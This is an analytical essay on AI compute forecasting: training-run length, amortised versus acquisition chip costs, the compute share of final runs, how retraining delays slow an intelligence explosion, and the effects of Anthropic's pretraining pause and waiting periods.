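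Emberson and Edelman estimate that about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from running the chips for longer. (If run length grew 1.4-fold while total compute grew fivefold, the share would be about a fifth on a logarithmic scale.) A forecast that extrapolates total compute without separating out run length therefore overstates growth after runs stop getting longer.

The next table shows the size of the error if everything else continues as before. The figures in brackets show how much later than forecast the largest run would reach a given size.

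| Years after runs stop getting longer | Forecast 5-fold, actual 3.6-fold | Forecast 4.8-fold, actual 3.2-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times too high (3 months) | 1.5 times too high (4 months) |
| 3 | 2.7 times too high (10 months) | 3.4 times too high (13 months) |
| 5 | 5.4 times too high (16 months) | 7.6 times too high (21 months) |

Better algorithms shorten the delay. If software efficiency triples each year, the 16 months in the last row fall to eight or nine months when measured in effective compute.

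Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster, either in larger data centres or by spreading a run across several, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, but finding enough chips is difficult. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's total stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time needed to build the next expansion. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while by taking a larger share of it. Suppose a developer's largest run uses a quarter of its chips, and the compute used for its largest run grows fivefold a year. The developer will need all its chips after almost three years if runs keep getting longer, or after about 20 months if they don't.

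Run length could also fall. If AI speeds up research until software efficiency doubles every month, the best run is about 44 days long, a sixth of the 8.6-month limit. On the same chips, each run would use about a sixth as much physical compute. Extrapolating the recent trend would then predict longer runs when runs were getting shorter. Cotra and Denain's finding that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved faster since early 2026 may be an early sign of faster software progress, if it reflects better algorithms and not just larger runs.

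The risk of this error depends on where a forecast's compute figures come from. It is highest in simple extrapolations of the largest run, and in any model whose user sets the growth of compute to match that trend. *GATE* and the AI Futures Model start from the supply of chips, so they don't automatically include growth from longer runs. While runs are still getting longer, they can instead underestimate growth in the largest run, because it grows faster than the computing power behind it.

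Some forecasts already treat run length as a separate input. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that runs could last from two to nine months, and the longest would allow 4.5 times as much training as the shortest on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Model counts*, which projects how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, includes run length among its uncertain inputs.

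## How the cost of training chips is spread over time

A developer pays for its chips before using them and can use them for years, but a single training run needs them for only a few months. Forecasters who start from a supply of chips can ignore the price and count how many chips the run uses and for how long. Many forecasts start from spending instead, because analysts can extrapolate budgets and compare them with a company's revenue or the size of the world economy. To convert dollars into FLOP, these forecasters need a rule for how much of a chip's price to charge to each run.

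The chip cost of a training run can be counted as the acquisition cost, which is the full price of the chips the run needs, or as the amortised cost, which is the share of that price for the part of the chips' life that the run uses.

### One chip under both rules

*GATE* gives a price of about $30,000 for an Nvidia H100, which can perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Each dollar therefore buys about 10^18 FLOP a year.

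A three-month run gets a quarter of a year's work out of each chip. If the run's cost includes the chip's whole price, a dollar buys 0.25 × 10^18 FLOP. If the chip instead works at full capacity for three years, and each run's cost includes only the share of the price for the time it uses, a dollar buys 3 × 10^18 FLOP. That is 12 times as much for the same chip and the same run, because the chip's working life is 12 times the length of the run.

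For a run of 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a developer would need about 133,000 of these chips for three months. The acquisition cost would be $4 billion and the amortised cost about $330 million. If the same run took six months, it would need half as many chips, so the acquisition cost would fall to $2 billion but the amortised cost would stay the same. A forecast based on acquisition cost must therefore also include the length of the run.

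These figures assume the chips run at peak speed. At the 41% of peak speed that the Olmo team achieved, both costs would be about 2.4 times higher, and servers, networking and cooling would add more. The factor of 12 would stay roughly the same after these adjustments.

### Charging a run for the value its chips lose

Chips don't stop working after exactly three years, but they become less valuable as better ones come onto the market. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculated amortised cost from this loss of value. They assumed that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%, because computing power per dollar had been improving at that rate. The calculation has two steps:

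value at start of run = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × age)

amortised cost = value at start of run × (1 − 10^(−0.14 × length))

Here age is the time from when the chips became available to the start of the run, and length is how long the run lasted, both in years. Developers rarely publish how long a run took, so the paper used an approximation that needs only the total chip-hours.

Cottier and colleagues estimated, for example, that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, probably on Nvidia A100 chips, which became available around August 2020. If the run took 100 days, the chips were about 1.75 years old when it began and had already lost 43% of their value. During the run they lost about another 5% of the original price, or $40 million. The paper's estimate, which includes a small amount for electricity, is also $40 million.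 By this accounting, about half of the original value was left when the run ended.

The paper's estimate of the amortised cost of Google's Gemini Ultra is $30 million. Cottier and colleagues found that acquisition costs were generally 10 to 100 times amortised costs, which would put Gemini Ultra's acquisition cost between $300 million and $3 billion.

The two measures grew at almost the same rate. Among 41 models in the top ten by training compute when they came out, amortised cost rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0- to 2.9-fold, and acquisition cost rose 2.5-fold a year. A forecaster who needs only the growth rate can use either measure, but the estimated cost of a run differs greatly between them. If the amortised trend continues from GPT-4, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

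The weakest part of the method is its estimate of how much value chips lose before the run. The paper lists the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17%, whereas the formula implies a fall of almost half over two years. If GPT-4's chips had lost only 17% before the run, its amortised cost would have been about $56 million. Cottier and colleagues also calculated costs from cloud rental prices, and these were about twice as high on average. They considered their amortised estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs. Even a factor of four is much smaller than the 20-fold gap between GPT-4's acquisition and amortised costs.

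A forecast that starts from a developer's whole budget for a model also has to subtract the cost of staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their equity, made up 29–49% of the development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Computing hardware made up 47–64%, and energy 2–6%.

### The case for counting the whole purchase

Training GPT-4 had an amortised cost of $40 million, but someone first had to buy $800 million of hardware. Acquisition cost is therefore the better measure for questions about who can train a frontier model or how much money a company must raise to start. Cottier and colleagues recommend it for judging barriers to entry and financial risk, and amortised cost for the economics of training and using models over a longer period.

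Renting doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Cottier and colleagues mostly used rental prices for three-year commitments, because large customers usually pay close to those prices even when they commit for less time. A developer that signs for three years owes money for most of the chips' useful life, whatever happens to its model, so the arrangement is closer to buying the chips in instalments than to renting them for one run.

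The amortised cost calculated by Cottier and colleagues also leaves out interest on the money tied up in chips. If a developer borrowed $30,000 at 8% a year to buy a chip, three months' interest would be $600, adding about a quarter to an amortised charge of around $2,300.

The upfront cost of training clusters has grown quickly since GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the cost of the cluster that trained xAI's Grok 3 at about $4 billion, and estimates that a cluster then under construction, with 400,000 newer Nvidia chips, would cost about $17 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates that the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. A six-month run on that system might have an amortised cost of around $40 billion, but could not happen unless someone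 had financed the other $160 billion.

The argument for charging the full price of the chips to one training run is weaker for estimates of how much training a given amount of spending can buy over several years. After a run, the developer still has the chips and can use them for the next model, for experiments or for customers. Charging their full price to the first run would make this later work look free.

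### What the forecasting models do

Epoch AI's model-count forecast starts from the acquisition cost of the largest cluster, which it multiplies by the computing power a dollar buys and by the length of the run. In the median scenario, the cluster's price rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, and the length of the run starts at 100 days. The conservative and aggressive scenarios reach $30 billion and $1 trillion.

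This calculation uses the full price of the chips, but it doesn't understate compute because its input is the price of a cluster, not the budget for one run. Errors arise when the dollar figure and the conversion rate account for the cost of chips differently. A forecaster who assumed that an amortised budget, such as GPT-4's $40 million, had to buy the chips outright would estimate far too small a run. Treating the price of a $200 billion cluster as an amortised budget would make the estimate far too large.

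Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, a forecast of transformative AI from 2023, amortises explicitly. It starts with a run costing $61 million, and spreads the price of each chip over a lifetime of

1.2 / (r + 0.1) years

where r is the yearly growth in chip performance. At 30% growth, a chip lasts three years. If chips stopped improving, it would last 12 years, because nothing better would replace it. A dollar would then buy four times as much computation from the same chip, which partly makes up for the end of hardware progress.

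The model's figure for 2023 is 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is lower than in the H100 example because it is based on a much slower chip, priced at $5,000. At that rate, a budget of $61 million buys about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest run at the time. If the whole price of the chips counted toward a three-month run, the same budget would buy only 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

In *GATE*, the planner pays for additions to a shared stock of chips, so chip costs aren't charged to individual runs. Depreciation removes about 30% of this stock a year. At this rate, a dollar spent on chips eventually provides 10^18 / 0.3, or about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, close to the three-year figure in the earlier example.

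*GATE*'s 30% depreciation rate covers both physical wear and obsolescence, but only wear reduces the number of FLOP a chip can perform. An obsolete chip computes as fast as before and is worth less only because newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues give some evidence that wear is fairly slow. The open model BLOOM was trained on a cluster of 384 A100 chips, which had one or two failures a week. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted at least 3.7 years, and the manufacturer repairs or replaces many faulty chips under warranty. *GATE* may therefore remove old chips too quickly, unless developers scrap working chips to free up power and space for new ones.

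These depreciation rules give similar charges for three months' use of a new $30,000 chip. *GATE*'s figure in the table is the share of the chip's lifetime output produced in its first three months, converted to dollars.

| Source | Rule | Charge for three months |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Capacity decays at a rate of 30% a year | $2,200 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Value falls by 28% a year | $2,300 |
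| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Three-year life at 30% growth in performance | $2,500 |
| Epoch AI, model counts | Value falls by 36% a year | $3,200 |
| Full charging | The run pays for the whole chip | $30,000 |

The 36% rate comes from Epoch AI's check on the model-count forecast, which estimated the hardware cost of all the models in each scenario. Epoch AI calculated both acquisition and amortised cost, and concluded that the best estimate lay between them because some clusters would train more than one model.

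The Full Takeoff Model seems at first to be about money, since one of its three factors is the dollars spent on FLOP for the largest run. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* breaks this down further:

dollars on the largest run = dollars on FLOP worldwide × fraction of the world's FLOP used for the run

The report then interprets "dollars" as something like a number of chips, and "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip, which avoids forecasting how far demand would push up chip prices. The cost of a run therefore covers a share of the world's chip time, not the chips themselves. Davidson thought a single run could realistically use at most about 10% of the FLOP available in a year, for example by taking 30% of the world's computing power for four months. The rest of the world's chips, and the run's own chips during the other eight months, remain available for other work.

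Under this rule, the largest run can grow without anyone buying more chips. In 2022, Davidson estimated that the run could grow roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold by using a greater fraction of existing chips, and expected much of that room for growth to be gone by 2030. In a forecast based on acquisition cost, the same growth would appear as a huge increase in spending on the run, even though the world's total spending on chips had not changed.

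### What the chips do between runs

In an accumulation model, training never stops, so the chips can always be used and it is natural to spread their cost over their useful life. In a from-scratch model, the cost of a run depends on how the chips are used between runs.

The next table returns to the $30,000 chip with a three-year life, and spreads its price equally over the time it is in use.

| Use of the chip over three years | Charge to each three-month run | FLOP per dollar |
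|---|---|---|
| One run, then nothing | $30,000 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| One run a year, idle in between | $10,000 | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| One run a year, with other work in between | $2,500 | 3 × 10^18 |
| Twelve runs without a break, or one continuous run | $2,500 | 3 × 10^18 |

Separate runs cost the same per FLOP as a continuous one if the developer keeps its chips busy between runs. Developers usually have plenty of other uses for them, including experiments, reinforcement learning on an existing base model, and inference for customers. A frontier developer that is short of computing power is unlikely to leave its newest chips idle for nine months of the year.

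A cluster soon becomes too small for a frontier training run on its own. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a new cluster that can complete a frontier run in three months can supply only a fifth of the compute for a new three-month run a year later, and 4% after two years. The developer can combine the old chips with newer ones in a larger run, if the network connecting them is fast enough, or move them to inference and experiments. An accumulation model doesn't have to specify what happens to the old chips, because it adds their work and the work of new chips to the same total.

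Amortised cost can understate the cost of training even when the chips stay busy, if other work is valuable enough. Suppose customers would have paid $5,000 to use a chip for three months, but the developer uses it for training instead. The developer gives up $5,000 of income, while the cost recorded in its accounts is $2,500. Rental prices partly reflect this lost income, which may be one reason they produced higher estimates of training cost than the depreciation method. Cottier and colleagues think rental prices overstate what frontier developers actually pay, since most of them own their hardware or have private deals.

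### How much compute goes to the final run

Even with a consistent rule for spreading the cost of chips over time, a forecaster can overestimate the cost of a training run by counting all of a developer's compute spending toward it. Besides the final run, which produces the weights the developer releases, researchers use chips for small test runs, failed attempts, evaluations and other models.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. The final run would then account for 25–83% of the total, and about 45% in the median case. They based this on a few older examples:

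- The developers of OPT-175B put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- BLOOM's final run used only about 37% of the project's energy.
- An estimate for Meta's AI systems as a whole gave one unit of compute for experiments for every two for training, although "training" included some retraining and tuning.
- For GPT-3, training the smaller published versions added 14% to the compute of the main run, but this leaves out failed runs and other experiments.

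More recent figures suggest a much smaller share at large developers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, which is about 6% of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the older ones, because the $7 billion also paid for serving customers and for research unrelated to GPT-4.5. But it is more relevant to a forecast that starts from a company's total compute budget.

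A reviewer of *GATE* raised a related objection in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, noting that the model did not appear to specify how much compute goes to AI research experiments. The reviewer thought these experiments used more compute than either training or useful inference. *GATE* represents research by the money spent on it, and its planner divides all usable chips between training and inference. If experiments take up a large share of those chips, *GATE* allocates too many to training and inference.

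Forecasts for the whole world need a similar adjustment. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's model-count forecast, all notable models together use about five times as much training compute as the largest run. Assigning the entire total to one model would overestimate the largest run by a factor of about five, even before subtracting any compute for experiments. This matters for *GATE*, whose single planner combines all training into one run.

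### How the choice of rule shifts forecast dates

If a budget covers only the amortised cost of the chips, charging their full price to a three-month run understates the compute the budget can buy by a factor of 12 in the H100 example. The table shows how long forecast growth would take to make up that factor at different rates.

| Growth in compute per year | Forecast too late by |
|---|---|
| 15-fold (effective compute, fivefold chips and threefold software) | 11 months |
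| 5-fold | 19 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6.1 years |

Calibrating the forecast to the size of a recent run removes this error until the ratio between the two costs changes. If developers doubled the length of their runs from three months to six, each dollar of acquisition cost would buy twice as many FLOP per run. A forecast that still used the conversion rate for three-month runs would leave out this increase.

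Forecasts that use amortised costs can give dates that are too early, because they can overlook how many chips a run needs. The problem is clearest when a forecast limits spending on one run to a share of gross world product. The Direct Approach model does this, with an 80% interval for the limit of about 0.01% to 1.5%. In 2023, 1% would have been about $1.2 trillion. If that were the amortised cost of a three-month run on chips with a three-year life, the chips would cost about $14 trillion, or 12% of gross world product. Factories might take many years to make that many chips, and other users would have to pay for them during the remaining 33 months. Davidson's method is less prone to this error because it first estimates the world's total supply of FLOP and then limits the share that one run can use.

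The amortised figure also assumes that chips stay busy. If they are in use only half the time, a dollar buys half as much training as the figure suggests. At fivefold annual growth, that is a delay of only about five months, but demand could fall for many developers at once. A disappointing model might leave its developer with fewer customers and less reason to start another run, when other companies also had chips to spare.

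Treating a developer's whole compute budget as one run causes an error in the opposite direction. For GPT-4.5, this would overstate the run's compute by a factor of 17.5, making a forecast about 21 months too early if training compute grows fivefold a year. Calibration would again remove the error, as long as the largest run's share of the budget stayed constant. But a developer that raised that share from 6% to 30% could make its largest run five times bigger without any new chips, an increase equal to a year of recent growth.

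The two mistakes can also offset each other. If a forecaster assigned all of OpenAI's $7 billion to one run and charged that run the full price of its chips, the H100 figures would give about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10^27 from amortising the $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5 over three years. The forecast would look accurate at first, but would become less accurate once the length of runs or their share of spending changed.

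## How retraining slows the feedback from AI to AI research

Time spent on training slows the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Davidson tried to measure this effect in a rough research note that Forethought published in March 2025. He calculated the slowdown in two ways and got about 20% from one and a factor of three from the other.

### Counting doublings of software

The simpler calculation depends on how many times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. The lower this number, the faster progress accelerates. For a company that has fully automated AI research and never needs to retrain, Davidson estimates the number at about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

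With retraining, AI development becomes a cycle of improving the software and then training a new model with it. To double the pace of the cycle, the company has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software halve the research step, as before. To halve the training step, the company can use one more doubling of training efficiency to save time instead of making the model better. It trains an equally capable model with half as much compute, which takes half as long on the same chips. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five.

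Retraining makes a much bigger difference in an aggressive scenario where a single doubling of software doubles the pace of progress, because the extra doubling for training raises the number of doublings required from one to two. Progress still accelerates in both scenarios, so Davidson concluded that retraining would not prevent a software intelligence explosion.

The calculation assumes that research stops while a model trains. In practice researchers keep working, which should reduce the delay. But the calculation also leaves out that research gets harder before the AI doing it improves. After six doublings, for example, further improvements are harder to find than after five, while the AI doing the research is still only five doublings better.

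This loss can be large. If the speed of research is proportional to the AI's productivity, six doublings without retraining would make progress 2^(6/5), or 2.3, times as fast. If the company used one doubling to save time and the AI were half as productive as a result, progress would be only 1.15 times as fast. The pace would double only after ten doublings, since 2^(10/5) / 2 = 2.

In the notation of Davidson and Houlden's model, retraining raises the number of doublings from N to N × (1 + λα). With N = 5, the result is six only if improvements don't get harder to find as software gets better (β = 0). Otherwise it is between six and ten, if λα is at most 1. Progress still accelerates, but the slowdown can be well above 20%.

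### Davidson's spreadsheets

Davidson's other calculation uses two spreadsheets, one with retraining and one without. Both begin on the day a company finishes training an AI that can do all AI research. The training run took 100 days and 10^29 FLOP, and the company's supply of chips stays the same afterwards. Software is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025.

In the spreadsheet without retraining, every new algorithm immediately makes the AI more productive, as in an instant-upgrade model. In the other, half of the compute goes to research and half to what Davidson calls continuous retraining. Each FLOP of training counts at the efficiency of the day and joins the original 10^29, and the AI's productivity rises in proportion to the total. In symbols, with every quantity starting at 1 and time in days, his description amounts to

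- dK/dt = E / 60, the growth of total research
- S = K^r, software efficiency
- dE/dt = S / 200, the growth of effective training compute

At the start, the AI workforce needs 60 days to match all the research done before it, and half the chips need 200 days to repeat the original run. The exponent r is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. Without retraining, E equals S, and the pace of progress doubles after N = r/(r − 1) doublings of software, so N is 3 when r is 1.5.

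With retraining, progress is slow at first, because even much better algorithms take a while to add much to a total that took 100 days to build. In Davidson's results, effective training compute reaches 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP after 60 days, 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200. With N = 3, the equations above reproduce these figures to within a few percent. Each gain then speeds up the next until the AI's productivity becomes infinite, which Davidson treats as the end of the explosion, though real AI would reach some other limit sooner.

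| Software doublings needed to double the pace (N) | Months to infinity without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day initial run | With retraining, after a 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the last row, software also starts by improving more than twice as fast as in the others. Retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long after a 100-day run, and 2 to 2.5 times as long after a 30-day run. Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or improvements that need no retraining were large.

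The spreadsheet with retraining is an accumulation model that uses the same training rule as equation 1 in *GATE*. It therefore measures how long it takes to train better algorithms into an existing model, but not how much is lost by discarding that model's weights.

Davidson's threefold slowdown doesn't include the research that the company gives up by using half its compute for training. Without retraining, the company could use all its compute for research, which should double the speed of research. But Davidson set both spreadsheets so that software would take 35 days to double if the initial AI workforce stayed the same, so research begins at the same speed in both. If the spreadsheets accounted for the extra compute, the explosion without retraining would take about 2.5 months instead of 5, and the slowdown would be about sixfold, with a factor of two coming from the division of compute.

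Splitting compute between training and research also slows training. With N = 3, the equations give 15 months when training gets half the compute, and about 11 if the company could use all of it for training without slowing research. Davidson's spreadsheet gives 16 months for the even split, perhaps because it calculates in larger steps. Changing the split would help very little, because the later stages of the explosion depend on the product of the two shares, which is largest when they are equal.

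### Why the two calculations disagree

Davidson says the two calculations differ because they assume different run lengths. The count of doublings assumes that the company shortens its runs as progress speeds up. By the time software is improving ten times as fast, a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days. The spreadsheet instead starts with both fast progress and a long run.

His 30-day version supports this explanation, and a ten-day run supports it further, because with N = 3 the equations then give a slowdown of about a third, fairly close to 20%. The right estimate therefore depends partly on how suddenly AI takes over research. If automation is gradual, developers have time and a growing incentive to shorten their runs. But a company that unexpectedly finds that its latest model can replace its researchers would still have training methods designed for a run of several months.

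### What changes if every model starts from scratch

Davidson's note links to a variant by the researcher Ege Erdil in which developers must train each new model from scratch, but it doesn't give the results. To see roughly how much this requirement could matter, suppose in a simple version that the company trains one model after another for 100 days each, using half of its chips and the algorithms available on the first day of each run. The company uses its best finished model for research, and everything else is as in the equations with N = 3.

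The run that begins on day 0 has half the compute of the original run and the same algorithms, so it produces a worse model and the company keeps its old one. By day 100, algorithms are 4.4 times as efficient. The run that begins then finishes on day 200 and produces a model 2.2 times as productive as the original. The table gives the productivity of the best usable AI relative to the start.

| Day | Instant-upgrade | Accumulation | From scratch, 100-day runs |
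|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 220 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 200 | Infinite | 13 | 2.2 |
| 300 | Infinite | 160 | 4.5 |
| 400 | Infinite | 30,000 | 11 |
| Day on which AI is at least a million times as productive | 119 | 427 | 1,100 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that, after AI automates research, software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient before reaching effective limits. A millionfold gain, the bottom of that range, is therefore a less arbitrary endpoint than an infinite one. Reaching it takes about four months in the instant-upgrade model, 14 months in the accumulation model and three years in the from-scratch model.

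Training from scratch does poorly in this comparison because the company never changes the length of its runs. With 50-day runs, it would pass a millionfold gain around day 950, and it would do better still by matching each run to the current speed of progress. With a constant supply of chips and steady software progress, a run of the best length has only a moderate disadvantage: it produces a model with 1/e, or about 37%, of the effective compute that an accumulation model would have by then. Most of the difference between 427 and 1,100 days comes from the fixed length of the runs rather than the loss of old weights.

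### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite progress

A reviewer of Davidson's 2023 report raised the general form of this objection in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, arguing that growth can become infinite by a particular date only if the delay between discovering an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. The reviewer's main example was the time organisations need to rearrange their work around new technology, but the argument also applies to retraining.

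Suppose every improvement takes at least 100 days to reach the AI that does the research. Between day 0 and day 100, the company can use only improvements it found before day 0, so its AI has finite productivity and makes a finite amount of progress. Between day 100 and day 200, it uses the improvements from the first 100 days, which are also finite, so progress by day 200 is finite. The same reasoning applies to each later interval. Any date falls within a finite number of intervals, so progress by that date is finite.

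A further necessary condition is that an AI workforce that never improves makes only finite progress in a finite time. Most models of research satisfy it because they assume that improvements become harder to find, or at least no easier.

The argument rules out infinitely good software, but it allows extremely fast growth. In an aggressive case, the pace of progress doubles with each doubling of software quality, and the first doubling would take 69 days at the initial pace. Without a delay, software becomes infinitely good on day 100. With a 100-day delay, it is 2.7 times its starting level on day 100, 15 times on day 200 and about 8,400 times on day 300. By day 400, the multiple would have hundreds of digits, far beyond any physical limit. The delay in this case postpones the explosion by several months but hardly makes it less abrupt.

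A shrinking delay can remove even the ban on infinity. If the first delay lasts 100 days and each later one is half as long as the one before, all the delays together last only 200 days:

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200

Infinitely many rounds of improvement then fit into 200 days, so the interval-by-interval argument no longer covers day 200. This happens only if the delays shrink quickly enough. If they last 100 days, then 50, 33, 25 and so on, their sum grows without limit, so progress remains finite on every date. Progress also remains finite if the delays halve for a while and then stop shrinking, even at a single hour.

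### How developers could reduce the delay

Developers can shorten their runs, as Davidson's count of doublings assumes. Seven halvings would reduce a 100-day run to less than a day. Each halving uses up one doubling of training efficiency, which is a small loss if software eventually becomes a million times as efficient, or doubles in efficiency about 20 times.

However, halving the computation in a training run doesn't always halve the time it takes. Each update starts from the weights that the last one produced, so more chips can process more data per update but can't run successive updates at the same time. If a better algorithm saves computation within each update but needs just as many updates, the run gets shorter only if each update takes less time, and communication between chips limits how fast an update can be. Davidson warned that retraining could slow the explosion much more if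 developers cannot spread the work over their chips well enough.

Some improvements don't need a new training run, such as better prompting, better tools and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the same chips can run more copies of a model. Davidson thought fine-tuning might also count. These changes can reach researchers within days or weeks, and developers' practice of improving one base model for many months suggests that they can add up to a lot.

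Improvements that work without retraining would have to make up a large share of all software progress to drive an explosion on their own. In the equations above, their share, measured on a logarithmic scale, has to be greater than 1 − 1/N. That is more than two thirds if N = 3, but only a little over one third if N = 1.5. The reviewer's argument doesn't apply above this threshold, because the improvements that researchers can use immediately are enough to make progress accelerate without limit.

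The same reviewer thought takeoff could easily be faster than Davidson's 2023 estimate. A new prompting strategy or a method like chain of thought, in which a model reasons in text before answering, might be the last advance needed to reach general AI within a few years. The fixed-delay argument was therefore a criticism of Davidson's model, not a prediction of slow takeoff.

### The bias of instant-upgrade models

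Forecasts that apply every new algorithm as soon as it is discovered tend to make takeoff look too fast, and the error grows as AI speeds up its own development. Calibrating these forecasts to past AI models accounts for a 90-day wait at today's pace, when the latest algorithms are less than twice as good as those in use. If software doubles every month, the same wait makes the gap a factor of about 8, and in Davidson and Houlden's median case the gap is in the hundreds.

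Davidson's 2023 report predicts significantly superhuman AI within a year after AI can do all human jobs, according to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The retraining delay matters a great deal in that final year and much less in the roughly three years before it.

Davidson's 2023 report also dealt with some other delays indirectly. It treated the practical difficulty of automating only part of a job as a reason to expect a smaller gap in training requirements between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The reviewer accepted that a smaller gap and an explicit delay would both shorten the measured takeoff, but objected that they could produce very different growth along the way, because an explicit delay would also limit how fast takeoff could go near the end.

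How much too fast a forecast that assumes instant upgrades is depends on how developers train and improve their models. In Davidson's spreadsheets the error is a factor of three. It would be much smaller if developers had already shortened their training runs or if most improvements didn't need retraining, and it could be larger if every new model had to be trained from scratch on a fixed schedule.

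### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by at least six weeks is a more practical test of these assumptions. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, partly because research continued. Simple versions of the three treatments show what else can make the estimate so small.

In an instant-upgrade model, the pause has no lasting effect. The size of the largest run depends on the developer's chips and algorithms, and neither is worse when training resumes.

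Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and all training stops for six weeks while research continues at its usual speed. In an accumulation model, the developer never recovers the lost training, but the loss soon becomes small relative to total training. The next table shows how far the developer remains behind its original path.

| Time since training resumed | Remaining delay |
|---|---|
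| None | 42 days |
| 3 months | 20 days |
| 6 months | 10 days |
| 12 months | 2 days |

The AI Futures Project's figure is therefore close to what an accumulation model would give if dangerous capabilities were a year away. The project's simulation includes much more than this calculation, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. Also, the actual pause affected only pretraining, and Anthropic could use the chips for other work in the meantime.

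If a forecast assumes that every AI model is trained from scratch, the pause's effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive depends on which model first becomes dangerous. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 134 days. After the pause, each model arrives 42 days later than planned, but it benefits from 42 more days of algorithmic progress and additional chips. If the next model would have been dangerous on the original schedule, dangerous capabilities arrive 42 days later. If it would have fallen just short, the extra progress might make it dangerous. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive 92 days earlier than without the pause, when they would have come with the following model.

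The chance of an earlier arrival is 42/134, or about 31%, if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between two models on a logarithmic scale. The average effect is then zero, because a 69% chance of losing 42 days balances a 31% chance of gaining 92. The median effect can differ from the average. In this example it would be a delay of 42 days, much longer than the AI Futures Project's two or three days.

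These calculations leave out the feedback from AI to research, which the pause also slows. While a new model is late, researchers have to work with an older one, and the progress they lose depends on how much the new model would have helped. One formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the next model raised the research labour available to Anthropic by 13%, research would go about 7% faster, and a six-week delay would set research back by a little under three days. If the model doubled research labour, the same delay would set it back by about 13 days.

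Researchers disagree about how strong the feedback already is. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts it below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, and this extra compute would explain much of the acceleration. If the lower estimate is right, a delay in the next model slows research less, and limits on research compute matter more.

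Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out. Unlike the delay, this directly reduces the effort spent on improving algorithms, so a forecast that includes only the delay will understate the combined effect.

### Why repeated waits matter more than one pause

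A wait that applies to every new model slows the feedback loop itself, while a single pause leaves the loop intact once training resumes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a speed limit on AI improving AI, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Lifland expects this shorter wait, if Anthropic keeps it throughout takeoff, to have a larger effect than the six-week delay. The following estimates are medians. Those for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

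| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The wait delays the earlier milestone by about its own length, as expected if it only shifted every model to a later date. It delays the later milestone by roughly twice as much, because AI is doing the research by then and using an older model for each round also slows the next round. The fixed-delay argument relies on the same mechanism.

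In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found a similar pattern with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, or between two and three times the length of the wait. They still considered this modest, because research continues with a model only slightly behind the best one.

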